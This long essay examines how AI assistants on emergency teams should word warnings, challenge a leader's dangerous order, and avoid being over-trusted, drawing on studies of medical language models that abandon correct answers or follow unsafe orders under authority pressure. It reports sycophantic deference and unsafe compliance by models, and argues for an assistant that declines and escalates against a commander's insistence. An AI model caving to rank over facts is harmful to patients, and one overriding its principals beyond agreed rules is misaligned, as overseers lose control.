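Wordiness was one of the specialists' complaints about the chatbot in the diabetic emergency. It does even more harm in speech, because a listener can't skim. A typical AI message about the girl's dose might be:

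"The adrenaline order may be wrong. For the reported weight of 20 kilograms, current paediatric guidelines recommend about 0.2 milligrams, not 2 milligrams. You may want to check the dose before it's given."

At 150 words a minute, this message takes about 18 seconds to speak, and the listener hears the correct dose after 11 seconds. It also doesn't name the person it is meant for, and it only implies what should happen next. A better format gives the addressee, the fact, the requested action and the source.

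"Dr Okafor, adrenaline is 0.2 milligrams, I heard two. Please confirm 0.2. Her father says 20 kilos."

| Part | Words | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | "Dr Okafor" | Makes one person responsible for answering |
| Fact | "adrenaline is 0.2 milligrams, I heard two" | Puts the right number first and reveals any mishearing |
| Requested action | "Please confirm 0.2" | Asks for a decision that takes a second to give |
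| Source | "Her father says 20 kilos" | Lets anyone with a better weight object |

This version takes about seven seconds and gives the correct dose after two. The source goes last so that the message still works if someone talks over that part. It is included because the father's estimate is the part of the calculation most likely to be wrong. In *Code Black*, Segal and colleagues argue that a dose display may be useful only if it clearly shows where patient information came from, how old it is and how uncertain it is. A spoken message has no room for all three, so the assistant should mention whichever is most likely to change the decision and put the rest on the screen.

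The AI should also word the requested action so that the decision stays with the person who has to make it. "Bring them out?" suits a fire commander better than "Evacuate the crew", which sounds like an order. Routine messages, such as "Rhythm check in ten seconds", don't need all four parts.

### Smoke, masks and a busy radio

A screen at the fire commander's post can show every crew's remaining air. For the two firefighters upstairs, smoke can hide a screen or a lamp, masks muffle voices, and thick clothing can dull a vibration. Many breathing sets therefore have small lights inside the mask to show how much air is left, and an alarm that sounds or vibrates when the air runs low.

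These signals work in smoke because they are against the firefighter's face or body, but each can convey only a simple message learned beforehand. A light can show that six minutes of air remain, but it can't easily show that the way out takes four or that the stairs are no longer safe. Such messages have to go by radio, where they take up the channel every other crew is using.

The assistant should give its first warning through a loudspeaker at the command post, not over the radio: "Command, upstairs crew has six minutes of air and needs four to get out. Bring them out? Reading is ten seconds old." The crew won't hear this, so the commander still has to radio them. If the commander doesn't answer and the fire service has approved the assistant warning crews directly, it should do so over the radio, where the safety officer can hear it too.

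A firefighter listening to the radio could easily mistake a fluent synthetic voice for the commander's. The assistant should begin with its own call sign and then the crew's: "Air monitor to upstairs crew, six minutes of air, four to get out." The crew then knows that the reading comes from a machine and that the commander hasn't yet ordered them to leave.

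## Challenging the commander across an authority gradient

Suppose Dr Okafor hears the assistant's correction and answers, "I said two. Give it." The assistant, which had only pointed out what looked like a slip of the tongue, now has to contradict the person whose orders it follows, in front of that person's team. Junior doctors and nurses often fail to do this even when they have noticed the error, and hospitals have trained them extensively to speak up.

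### Steep and flat gradients

An authority gradient can come from rank, experience, profession or control over someone's career. When it is steep, people who notice an error say nothing or back down after one question, as the flight engineer at Tenerife did. *Speaking Up*, a guide on LITFL, a website for emergency and intensive-care doctors, cites a 2010 survey of 6,500 American nurses and nurse managers. Of these, 84% said that more than a tenth of their colleagues took dangerous shortcuts, and 26% said the shortcuts had harmed patients. Only 17% had raised their concerns with the colleague involved.

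A gradient that is too flat can also harm the patient, because every order may start a discussion. Suppose the leader wants to give the next dose at three minutes and a colleague prefers five. If neither has the last word, they may still be arguing at six minutes, when either choice would have been better than the delay. The gradient should be steep enough for one person to settle such questions, but shallow enough for Maria to say that 20 mL is too much.

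An AI assistant could rank high or low on this gradient. If staff regard it as the authority on doses, even the leader may hesitate to overrule it. But it ranks below the most junior nurse if they regard it as just another alarm.

### Raising a concern in steps

A graded challenge raises a concern in steps of increasing force, so that a leader can correct a mistake early without losing face. Two common versions are CUS ("concerned", "uncomfortable", "safety") and PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency action). LITFL's variant of CUS replaces "uncomfortable" with "unsure" and adds "stop".

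| CUS, with "stop" added | PACE | What Maria might say |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm concerned" | Probe | "Do you know that's over the maximum?" |
| "I'm uncomfortable" | Alert | "I think that's ten times her dose" |
| "This is a safety issue" | Challenge | "That dose will harm her" |
| "Stop" | Emergency action | "Stop. I'm not giving this" |

Under the two-challenge rule, a team member who gets no adequate answer from the leader raises the concern at least twice before going up the chain of command and telling the whole team. *Tool*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, traces the rule to aviation and recommends keeping it for situations where someone may be at high risk of harm. The person challenged must acknowledge the concern. Any team member may also "stop the line", halting the work at once over an essential safety breach.

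LITFL describes graded approaches as effective and indirect speech, or "hint and hope", as ineffective. The experimental evidence is less clear. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) put trainee anaesthetists through a simulated airway emergency with a senior colleague who deliberately made wrong decisions, following either a more hierarchical or a more inclusive script. The trainees' likelihood of speaking up did not differ significantly between the two scripts. A modest effect is still possible, but a few minutes of inclusive behaviour may not offset years of working in a hierarchy.

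A 2024 obstetric study from Ontario presents hinting more favourably. The researchers staged the same emergency 13 times with 39 staff. In each run, the consultant obstetrician had secret instructions to make five mistakes, such as asking for a drug the patient should not have. The residents, nurses, midwives and family doctors almost always accepted the mistake or hinted at it rather than objecting directly. One obstetrician's example of a good hint was asking whether the doctor wanted the haemorrhage kit. In interviews, both leaders and juniors said they preferred hints, mainly because the mother was awake and an open challenge might damage her trust in the team.

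But the consultants already knew which decisions were wrong. The lack of direct challenges surprised them at first, and in the discussion afterwards they came to recognise the hints as challenges. A leader who believes an order is right has much less reason to look for a hidden objection, and some participants admitted that a tired or distracted leader could miss one.

The girl's father is at the bedside, so her team has a similar reason to be tactful. Saying "Adrenaline is 0.2 milligrams" should alarm him less than "You're about to overdose her" but is still direct. Other studies have found that leaders respond well to plain statements of fact.

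### Silence has causes other than fear

These failures suggest using an AI assistant to challenge dangerous orders. People stay silent because they fear embarrassment, conflict or punishment. An AI doesn't have these fears, so it would speak up whenever it detected a dangerous order, and the commander would hear the warning and correct the order.

Fear is a large part of why people stay silent, but LITFL's list of barriers also includes doubt about being right, reluctance to interrupt, mental overload and the belief that speaking up is someone else's job. An assistant can have versions of most of these problems. It may be unsure what it heard, or its designers may have told it to hold messages back. If it consists of several agents, each may leave it to another to speak up.

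People also stay silent about errors they haven't noticed. In the trial that compared two positions for the team leader, people rarely caught errors of any kind. A machine that checks every dose against the child's weight has an advantage here because it can detect dosing errors that people miss.

It also isn't clear that an AI without fear will challenge a commander freely, since language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of deference. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) describes conversations between models given roles of unequal rank, such as a judge and a lawyer. The models reproduced several human effects of power, though with some variation. These included compliance with harmful requests and authority bias, which Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*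 explains as favouring higher status over facts.

In PsyPost's *artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, Vijjini says that a chatbot starts speaking like a subordinate when someone tells it that it is one. A hospital that tells its assistant it is "the most junior member of the team" may therefore find that it also stays silent as a junior would. Describing the assistant's duties without mentioning its rank would be safer.

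### Language models that give way to senior doctors

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested deference on 308 multiple-choice questions about patients. Along with each case, the model read that a clinician had chosen a particular answer, and only the clinician's rank varied. When that answer was wrong, the models chose it this often:

| Who chose the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
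|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 5.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Resident | 6.9% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Attending physician | 9.1% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Specialist in the field | 16.7% | 9.9% | 14.9% |

These figures overstate how often the models deferred, because a model would sometimes have chosen the same wrong answer without advice. The differences between ranks are better evidence of deference. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a specialist's mistake more than two and a half times as often as a student's. Low rank also made good advice less useful. When a student chose the correct answer, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than with no advice. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a similar hierarchy across four levels of expertise in scientific, legal and medical tasks.

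An argument can persuade a model far more than rank does. Zhu and colleagues let GPT-4o answer first, then told it that its answer was wrong. When the challenge included neither rank nor an argument, GPT-4o changed 1.2% of its correct answers to the wrong one. Rank alone raised this to 3.8%, an invented but plausible clinical argument to 31.2%, and both together to 38.7%. A team couldn't rely on the model's stated confidence to detect such errors. In one set of high-risk cases, GPT-4o's average confidence was 91.5 out of 100 when its decision was wrong and 92.0 when it was correct.

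How people apply pressure also makes a large difference. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) had a simulated "Chief of Medicine" push harder over three turns, adapting to the model's replies. GPT-4o abandoned 96% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 16% when the user asked it to check again. But when Zhu and colleagues had a senior physician repeat one fixed sentence of disagreement ten times, the same model changed its answer in only 8.3% of cases, compared with 22.7% when the person claimed no rank. A single figure for how often a model gives way to authority is therefore little help in predicting how it would respond to an impatient team leader.

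GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models resist pressure much better. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) made false claims to 18 models about what a patient's record contained. They pushed five times, the last time citing a doctor named in the record. Most of the smaller models had given in by then. Claude Sonnet 5 never gave in, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did only occasionally.

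The test used only ten records. It also can't separate the effect of rank from that of persistence, because the doctor's authority came after four earlier pushes. The models only had to defend a fact written in front of them, which may be why Claude Sonnet 5 held firm here but sometimes followed the specialist in the test by Zhu and colleagues, where it had to defend a judgement. Challenging the order for 2 mg is closer to the easier task of defending a written fact, because the assistant has the girl's weight and the maximum dose.

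Models can defer more to a medical student than to a nurse, even when the nurse is likely to know more. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. When a user challenged a correct medical answer, the models gave it up 7.0% of the time. The odds of giving it up were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, 2.19 times as high for a medical student, and only 1.23 times as high for a nurse. An assistant with this bias might discount Maria, the nurse who can see what is in the syringe.

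One model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave in less than 1% of the time. It also judged all the answers, though its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters. Fake citations made the models less likely to abandon an earlier answer, perhaps because the models examined the citations more closely. A fluent argument about the patient seems harder for them to resist than a dubious reference.

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia et al., 2026) comes closest to the girl's case because it covers unsafe orders, such as one to ignore an allergy alert. The 20 models tested chose a harmful option in 14.3% of runs with neutral wording and in 16.0% when a superior gave the order, so rank added less than two percentage points. Adding a sentence that told the model to verify or escalate when a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety cut the rate under a superior's orders to 9.6%.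 (The paper's overall averages are higher than the figures for every separate condition, which can't be right, but these comparisons don't depend on them.) Hospitals should include such a sentence because it is easy to add, but they can't rely on it alone.

Neither reasoning nor medical training reliably stops a model from giving way to a mistaken authority. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was among the steadiest that Xiao and colleagues tested, but *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that "thinking" models can use their reasoning to justify an authority's wrong suggestion. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes an earlier test on medical images in which specialist medical models gave way more than 95% of the time. If the assistant consists of several agents, rank can also distort what they tell one another. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites an audit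 in which medical agent teams often relied on authority or majority opinion instead of evidence. The agent that checks doses should therefore be able to raise an alarm without a lead agent's approval.

### When the assistant should change its mind

An assistant that never gave way would also be dangerous. In an example from Tripathi and colleagues, a user wrongly says that a patient's potassium is 6.2 when the record shows 4.2. But a doctor at a real bedside who contradicts the record may have just spoken to the laboratory. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the right answer with a valid argument, it corrected 93.5% of its mistakes. Tripathi and colleagues altered a small medical model's internal activity to help it resist pressure. The model then held firm far more often, but in two of 100 correction tests it rejected information that was in the record.

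The assistant should change its recommendation when someone supplies a relevant fact, such as a new patient weight or test result. Rank, repetition and the number of people who agree shouldn't be enough. A language model may not be able to make that distinction under pressure, so ordinary software should enforce fixed limits such as the 1 mg maximum. The assistant can then consider the commander's argument without being able to change the limit.

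### Speaking is not the same as being heard

In an Australian survey, 29 health workers described an occasion when a colleague had challenged them. In all eight stories where a junior challenged a senior, the junior was respectful and the two reached agreement. Several of the seniors said they were grateful or impressed. When a senior challenged someone in a hostile way, that person gave in without being convinced, and in one case a patient then fell. The respondents were volunteers who chose their own stories, so the results are probably too positive. They are still encouraging for an AI assistant, which has no rank but can easily be polite.

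However, one of the seniors was impressed partly because the junior had shown courage, and an AI risks nothing when it speaks. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) found that because an AI had no stake in the outcome, it could raise challenges without the usual social complications, but its judgement also carried less weight. The participants were students, who had more time to think than the leader of an emergency team has. A doctor who will have to answer for the girl's treatment may be even less impressed by an objection from an AI that won't be held responsible for it.

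The assistant should base its challenge on its own calculation, rather than speak for a nervous nurse by announcing that "a team member has a concern about the dose". *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a similar form of relaying in groups of juniors and seniors. When the AI relayed dissent anonymously, the juniors felt excluded and thought they had little influence. They reported better experiences when the AI made its own counterarguments. Around a hospital bed, the leader could also easily guess who had raised the concern.

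Presenting the assistant as an authority probably wouldn't help either. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which a robot influenced people's answers more as a peer than as an authority, perhaps because people didn't see its authority as legitimate. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* reports that people preferred a humanlike AI but were more likely to obey one that sounded robotic. Neither finding comes from doctors in an emergency, but both support having the assistant state the number and the reason in a plain voice.

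The commander's reply to a challenge also affects the rest of the team. In *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, a nurse says that colleagues who aren't listened to during an emergency call won't escalate again. If the commander snaps at the AI assistant, other team members may keep their own doubts to themselves.

### Consulting a machine, then speaking up

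Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, studied whether people speak up after consulting an AI. They observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Zurich, in 45 teams of four, as each team treated a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition such as septic shock. Observers coded 9,850 actions and remarks by type, and the researchers calculated whether one type directly followed another more often than expected by chance. They compared the 22 teams that performed above the median with the other 23.

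In the table, a positive z-value means the second behaviour followed the first more often than expected, and a negative one means less often. Values beyond 1.96 in either direction count as significant. The last column gives the two-sided p-value for each z.

| Sequence | Teams | z | Printed p | Correct p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the AI, then speaking up | Better | 5.09 | 0.000 | below 0.001 |
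| Consulting the AI, then speaking up | Weaker | 0.87 | 0.273 | 0.38 |
| Consulting a colleague, then speaking up | Better | −2.06 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Consulting a colleague, then speaking up | Weaker | −1.92 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| Consulting the AI, then a new hypothesis | Better | 3.01 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Consulting the AI, then a new hypothesis | Weaker | 1.55 | 0.012 | 0.12 |

Most of the printed p-values don't match the z-values. The worst error makes the link between the AI and new hypotheses in weaker teams look significant when it isn't. In the text, the result for z = −1.92 is also called significant, although it doesn't meet the study's own threshold. Several printed p-values match the height of the normal curve at their z-values, but a p-value is the area in the curve's tails, so somebody may have used the wrong software function.

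The main result survives, because a z of 5.09 is far beyond chance. The gap between better and weaker teams also looks real. The difference between two independent z-values has a standard deviation of √2, so:

(5.09 − 0.87) ÷ √2 ≈ 3.0

The same calculation for new hypotheses gives about 1.0, which could easily be due to chance. Both calculations treat the coded remarks as independent, but remarks within one team are not, so the evidence is weaker than the figures suggest.

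The "AI agent" in this study was an adaptive ventilator that automatically adjusted a patient's breathing support. It did not talk, so it never challenged a doctor itself. Staff took information from the ventilator, and then a person objected. This sequence doesn't show that the ventilator caused the objection, because people may check a machine when they are already worried, and good teams may be better at following up what they find. The better teams didn't speak up significantly more often overall.

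Still, the study suggests that Maria may find it easier to say "the screen shows 0.2" than "you're wrong". Bienefeld and colleagues warn that people who hide behind the technology in this way might stop voicing equally valid doubts of their own.

### Challenging the tenfold dose

The assistant first has to work out how many steps it has time for. Suppose Maria could start injecting 25 seconds after the order. A ten-word message takes about four seconds to say, and the leader needs perhaps four more to answer:

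25 ÷ (4 + 4) ≈ 3

Four steps of CUS or PACE wouldn't fit. The assistant can leave out "I'm concerned", which gives the leader no information, and start with the number:

1. "Dr Okafor, adrenaline is 0.2 milligrams, I heard two. Confirm 0.2?" The leader can treat this as a slip and correct it in a word.
2. If the leader repeats the order: "Two milligrams is ten times her dose. Did you mean two millilitres?" The leader may have the right volume in mind and the wrong unit. The question also offers a way to change the order without admitting much of a mistake.
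3. If the leader still says 2 mg or doesn't answer: "Maria, please hold the adrenaline. It's over the maximum for any child. Dr Shah, please check." Dr Shah is the doctor managing the airway.

Each step adds a fact or brings in another person, because repeating the same sentence more loudly would give the leader no new reason to agree. If the leader replies that the girl actually weighs 25 kg, the assistant should recalculate, say that the dose is 0.25 mg, and still object to 2 mg.

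### When the commander insists

Suppose the leader answers, "I know the dose. Two milligrams, now." Because the leader has repeated the order, the assistant is much less likely to have misheard it. If the assistant mishears one order in 20 and the errors are independent, it would mishear the same order twice only once in 400 times, although a noisy room could easily make it mishear both times. The leader's insistence also makes it more likely that the order has a reason behind it.

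With many orders, the assistant should now give way. If the leader knowingly wants a repeat dose after two minutes and fifty seconds, one reminder is enough. But no correction to the girl's weight could justify 2 mg. The assistant has four options:

| Response | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey, and say no more | One person stays in command, who may know something the assistant doesn't | The girl may get ten times her dose, and the team may take silence for agreement |
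| Decline its own part | It takes no decision away from anyone | Maria can still inject the drug |
| Tell the nurse | She can stop the dose within seconds | She is caught between a machine and her superior, and a false warning delays a drug the girl needs |
| Alert a deputy or safety officer | Someone with more standing can intervene | That person may not exist, or may arrive too late |

An assistant can object aloud without breaking unity of command, the basis of the argument for obedience, because the commander still decides. If it could veto orders, the team would in effect have two commanders, one of whom couldn't see the patient. Under the two-challenge rule, even the most junior person should keep objecting when a patient may come to serious harm, and it would be odd to hold the assistant to a lower standard.

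The assistant is right to decline, but this achieves little here because it has no physical control over the drug. It can refuse to show 2 mg on Maria's screen as the dose to give. It should announce that refusal and continue its other tasks, such as timing the rhythm checks, because the patient still needs them despite the leader's mistake.

Telling Maria is harder to justify, because it moves the conflict onto someone with less power than the leader. But she is about to inject the drug, and she can't make a responsible choice if the assistant withholds what it knows. A short pause is also easier to reverse than an injection. AHRQ lets any team member halt the procedure ("stop the line"), so the hospital needs to decide beforehand whether that includes the assistant. A sensible rule would let the assistant ask for a pause only over a few listed dangers and have a person decide whether to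 continue.

Dr Shah is a better choice than a more senior doctor down the corridor because Dr Shah can answer immediately. At a bigger hospital, the assistant could page a deputy at the same time. It should make any such appeal within the leader's hearing, because AHRQ's rule requires the challenger to tell the whole team, and a secret appeal would damage trust even if it worked.

The best response is therefore to decline, warn Maria and call on Dr Shah in one message. If all three clinicians have understood the warning and still choose 2 mg, the assistant has no legitimate way to stop them. It should record the order, its objection and the dose Maria gives, then go back to helping. It should keep the objection in the record even though the others agreed, because it might otherwise change its view to match theirs. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer 22.0% of the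 time when three physicians unanimously backed a wrong one.

At the house fire, the commander might hear the air warning and reply, "They've found a child. Two more minutes." The commander has understood the warning and is accepting a risk, as commanders sometimes have to. The assistant should point out that two more minutes would leave no margin, and make sure the firefighters and the safety officer know this too. If the safety officer doesn't stop the search, the assistant should help by counting down the two minutes, and speak up again if the estimate gets worse.

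In the outage, refusing has much more effect because the assistant would run the command itself. Suppose the commander says, "Skip the copy and roll it back." If the company's standing instructions require a copy of the customers' orders, the assistant should refuse and say who can waive the requirement. If they don't, the commander is entitled to risk the orders on the company's behalf, and the assistant should obey once the commander clearly confirms.

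A hospital can rehearse the hardest case using the method from Ontario. A manikin replaces the child, and the leader secretly agrees to order ten times the correct dose and to insist on it. The rehearsal should measure whether the assistant backs down, whether Maria withholds the dose, and how long it takes anyone to challenge the order without the assistant's help.

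## When the team defers to the AI

Suppose it is the assistant that is wrong this time. The girl weighs 20 kg, but somebody has typed 10 kg into her record. Dr Okafor correctly orders 0.2 mg of adrenaline, and the assistant works out the dose from the record:

0.01 mg/kg × 10 kg = 0.1 mg

The AI says, "Dr Okafor, adrenaline is 0.1 milligrams, I heard 0.2. Please confirm 0.1. Her recorded weight is ten kilos." Apart from the incorrect weight, this message is as good as the one that corrected the order for 2 mg. If Dr Okafor accepts the correction, the girl will get half the dose she needs each time until someone notices.

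If the hospital lets the assistant ask for a pause only over a few listed dangers, the assistant can't ask Maria to hold a 0.2 mg dose. But a team that has learned to listen to the assistant may change a correct order after only one objection.

### Automation bias, justified trust and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, as Dr Okafor would by changing the dose to 0.1 mg. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as a fire commander might if an air sensor failed.

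Trust in a machine's advice is justified when the amount of checking fits how often that particular kind of advice is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. If leaders misstate one dose in 100 and one recorded weight in 100 is wrong, roughly half of the assistant's objections will be mistaken. Dr Okafor should therefore check the girl's weight before accepting the assistant's objection, which takes a few seconds because her father is in the room.

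Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or idea, whether it came from a machine, a colleague or one's own judgement. If Dr Okafor dismisses the warning without thinking about the weight, that is anchoring on the original order, even though the order is right. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments in which people in a hurry seemed to stick with whatever came first. In one, people who saw an AI's prediction first moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, people who made their own decision first accepted the AI's advice more often when they had more time.

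### Recommendations that arrived too late

Mastrianni and colleagues also ran an experiment with 35 clinicians, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians. Each heard 12 descriptions of injured patients, based on real cases at a children's hospital in Washington. After each description ended, they had 30 seconds to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether the patient needed neurosurgery.

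In three cases the clinicians had no help. In another three, a display summarised the findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could make exactly a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations against no help | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
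| Information alone against no help | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Information with recommendations clearly helped. About 56% of decisions were correct without any help, compared with about two-thirds when the display gave recommendations. Information alone had no clear effect, but the data don't show that adding recommendations made the difference, because the interval for that comparison includes 1.

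What clinicians did with the recommendations also raises doubts about how much they mattered:

| | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 306 | 102 |
| Clinician had finished before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| It appeared, and the final answer was right | 132 | 36 |
| It appeared, and the final answer was wrong | 69 | 34 |
| Clinician ran out of time | 2 | 1 |

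In a third of the cases with a correct recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared. Only 15 answers changed from wrong to right after it did. Answers that clinicians settled on while still listening were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point. These figures exclude people who later changed their answers, which explains part of the gap, but too few people did so to explain all of it. Clinicians may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation at the end, or the gap may be due to chance.

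Only two answers changed from right to wrong after a wrong recommendation appeared, but most clinicians had already decided by then. In the 12 cases where clinicians gave their first answer after seeing a wrong recommendation, they followed it six times. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a team would resist a wrong recommendation that came early.

It also tested people individually at a computer, with nobody senior watching. One surgical resident said that in a real emergency, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says." Another thought that disagreeing would be hard but possible, because doctors already learn to discount test results that don't fit the patient. In the girl's case, Maria may be under more pressure than Dr Okafor. If an AI with a reputation for accuracy gives the dose as 0.1 and a doctor gives it as 0.2, she could easily draw up the smaller dose because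 it seems safer.

### How often doctors stop unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used wrong advice that was harder to miss. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each examined six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

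The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping it. That is sensible in intensive care, where a senior colleague would probably reject the advice. In a cardiac arrest, the drug may be given before a senior colleague arrives, so 83% is the better guide, and about one in six unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

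These conditions favoured the doctors, who were under no time pressure and had prescribed their own doses before they saw the AI's. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which describes the same experiment, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. An order for 0.1 mg instead of 0.2 mg is a much less obvious error, because half the right dose for this girl would be right for a smaller child.

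The physicians wore gaze-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have noticed that the dose was strange without investigating why. Noticing this was enough to reject an extreme dose, but only someone who looks at the weight can find the error in the girl's case.

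A colleague can also argue for accepting the AI's advice. In one case per physician where that advice was unsafe, an actor playing the bedside nurse tried three times to talk the physician out of stopping the AI. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the advice to accepting it, but the nurse had no patient-specific medical arguments of the kind a real colleague might offer.

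### People with less experience

The doctors' results may not apply to everyone on a crisis team. Morey, Rayo and Woods studied nursing students in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (June 2025). *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), from TDAI, a data institute at Ohio State University, calls the study one of the largest experiments of its kind.

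Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated, from 0 to 10, how worried they were that each of ten patients was heading for an emergency. In some cases an AI gave its own estimate of the danger, marked the relevant data, or did both.

Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. Good performance meant being more worried about patients in danger than about stable ones, so a fall that large presumably means that participants worried more about the stable ones. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". The marked data had very little influence, even when they didn't support the prediction.

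Most of these people were still students, and they made their judgements alone. Even so, their results are a reason to worry about a new nurse on a resuscitation team, and about putting one large number on a screen. A display that showed "0.1 mg" in red and "10 kg" in small grey type would have much the same fault.

People with no training may not know that anything has gone wrong. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025), 25 novices treated a manikin that was bleeding heavily from the shoulder. ChatGPT played the emergency call taker and talked to them through a speaker. Twenty novices failed to control the bleeding properly. They rated their trust in the AI at 18.6 out of 25, and the five who succeeded rated it at 18.0. The two groups were also about equally confident in their own abilities.

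ChatGPT's instructions were inconsistent. It told 96% of participants to press on the wound but only 72% to keep pressing, and it told about half to reposition the victim, which can cause harm. In the conversation that Grace and colleagues present as typical, ChatGPT asked whether the victim was conscious and breathing. The caller said no, and ChatGPT moved on to the bleeding without finding out whether the victim was unconscious, not breathing, or both, and without mentioning CPR. The caller later said that ChatGPT "gave good advice".

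The experiment doesn't show that the AI caused the failures, because it had no group without an AI and those who failed received mostly the same instructions as those who succeeded. The sessions also took place in early 2024, with a model far weaker than today's. The lasting result is that trust in the AI had no visible connection with how well people did. A survey showing that hospital staff trust their assistant is therefore very little evidence about whether they should trust it.

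### Advice before or after the first decision

Making people decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. Mastrianni and colleagues cite several studies in which this made people less likely to accept AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Deciding first would help protect the girl from the 10 kg error, but it would also make the leader more likely to dismiss the warning about 2 mg.

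Time pressure is a reason to show the AI's recommendation first. In another cited experiment, people in a hurry responded faster when the recommendation came first and were about as accurate as with other arrangements. The participants weren't experts, so a trained commander might not benefit in the same way.

There is a good argument for letting the leader speak first on drug doses. If Dr Okafor works out the dose and the assistant then checks it, the team has two calculations, rather than the one it would have if Dr Okafor read the dose off the assistant's screen. If each calculation is wrong once in 100 times and the errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 times. The real gain is smaller, because both calculations may use the same wrong patient weight, but the second calculation takes so little effort that the team should still keep it.

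Later, when the team is looking for the cause of the arrest, the leader can ask people for their ideas before the assistant adds its own. This takes perhaps 20 seconds and makes it less likely that everyone will fix on the assistant's first suggestion. This step is unnecessary for a reminder about a rhythm check, which anyone can verify by looking at the clock.

The outage commander usually has more time than a resuscitation team. If the assistant names the software update as the cause, the commander can ask the operations lead for a separate opinion before reading the assistant's evidence. At the house fire, the commander doesn't know the air reading, so the assistant's warning has to come first. The crew then have to catch any error, which they can do by checking the gauges on their own breathing sets.

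### Inputs that someone can check

The evidence on explanations is discouraging. The physicians in Festor's study didn't look at explanations more when the advice was unsafe, and the marked data barely influenced the nursing students. But most of the explanations in the intensive-care study described how the supposed AI had reached its recommendation, which a doctor at the bedside can't verify. Showing an input is different, because the girl's father can correct a plain fact like "ten kilos" at once.

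Different wording could make this easier. When the assistant says "Please confirm 0.1", it is asking Dr Okafor to accept a conclusion. If its objection depends on a single uncertain fact, it could ask about that fact instead: "I have her weight as ten kilos. Is that right?" If the answer is 20, the objection no longer applies and nobody has to argue about the dose. No experiment described here has tested this wording, so a hospital should try it in rehearsals.

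Software can also catch some wrong inputs before they affect a dose. A typical five-year-old weighs about 18 kg and a typical one-year-old about 10 kg, so the assistant should flag a weight of 10 kg for a five-year-old as soon as someone enters it. An entry of 16 kg would look normal and produce a dose 20% too low, but an error of that size matters less.

### Stated uncertainty and guessing

If an assistant gave a confidence level with its advice, the team could check the doubtful advice and act quickly on the rest. This works only if confidence is higher for correct advice than for wrong advice, and in medical tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o's confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

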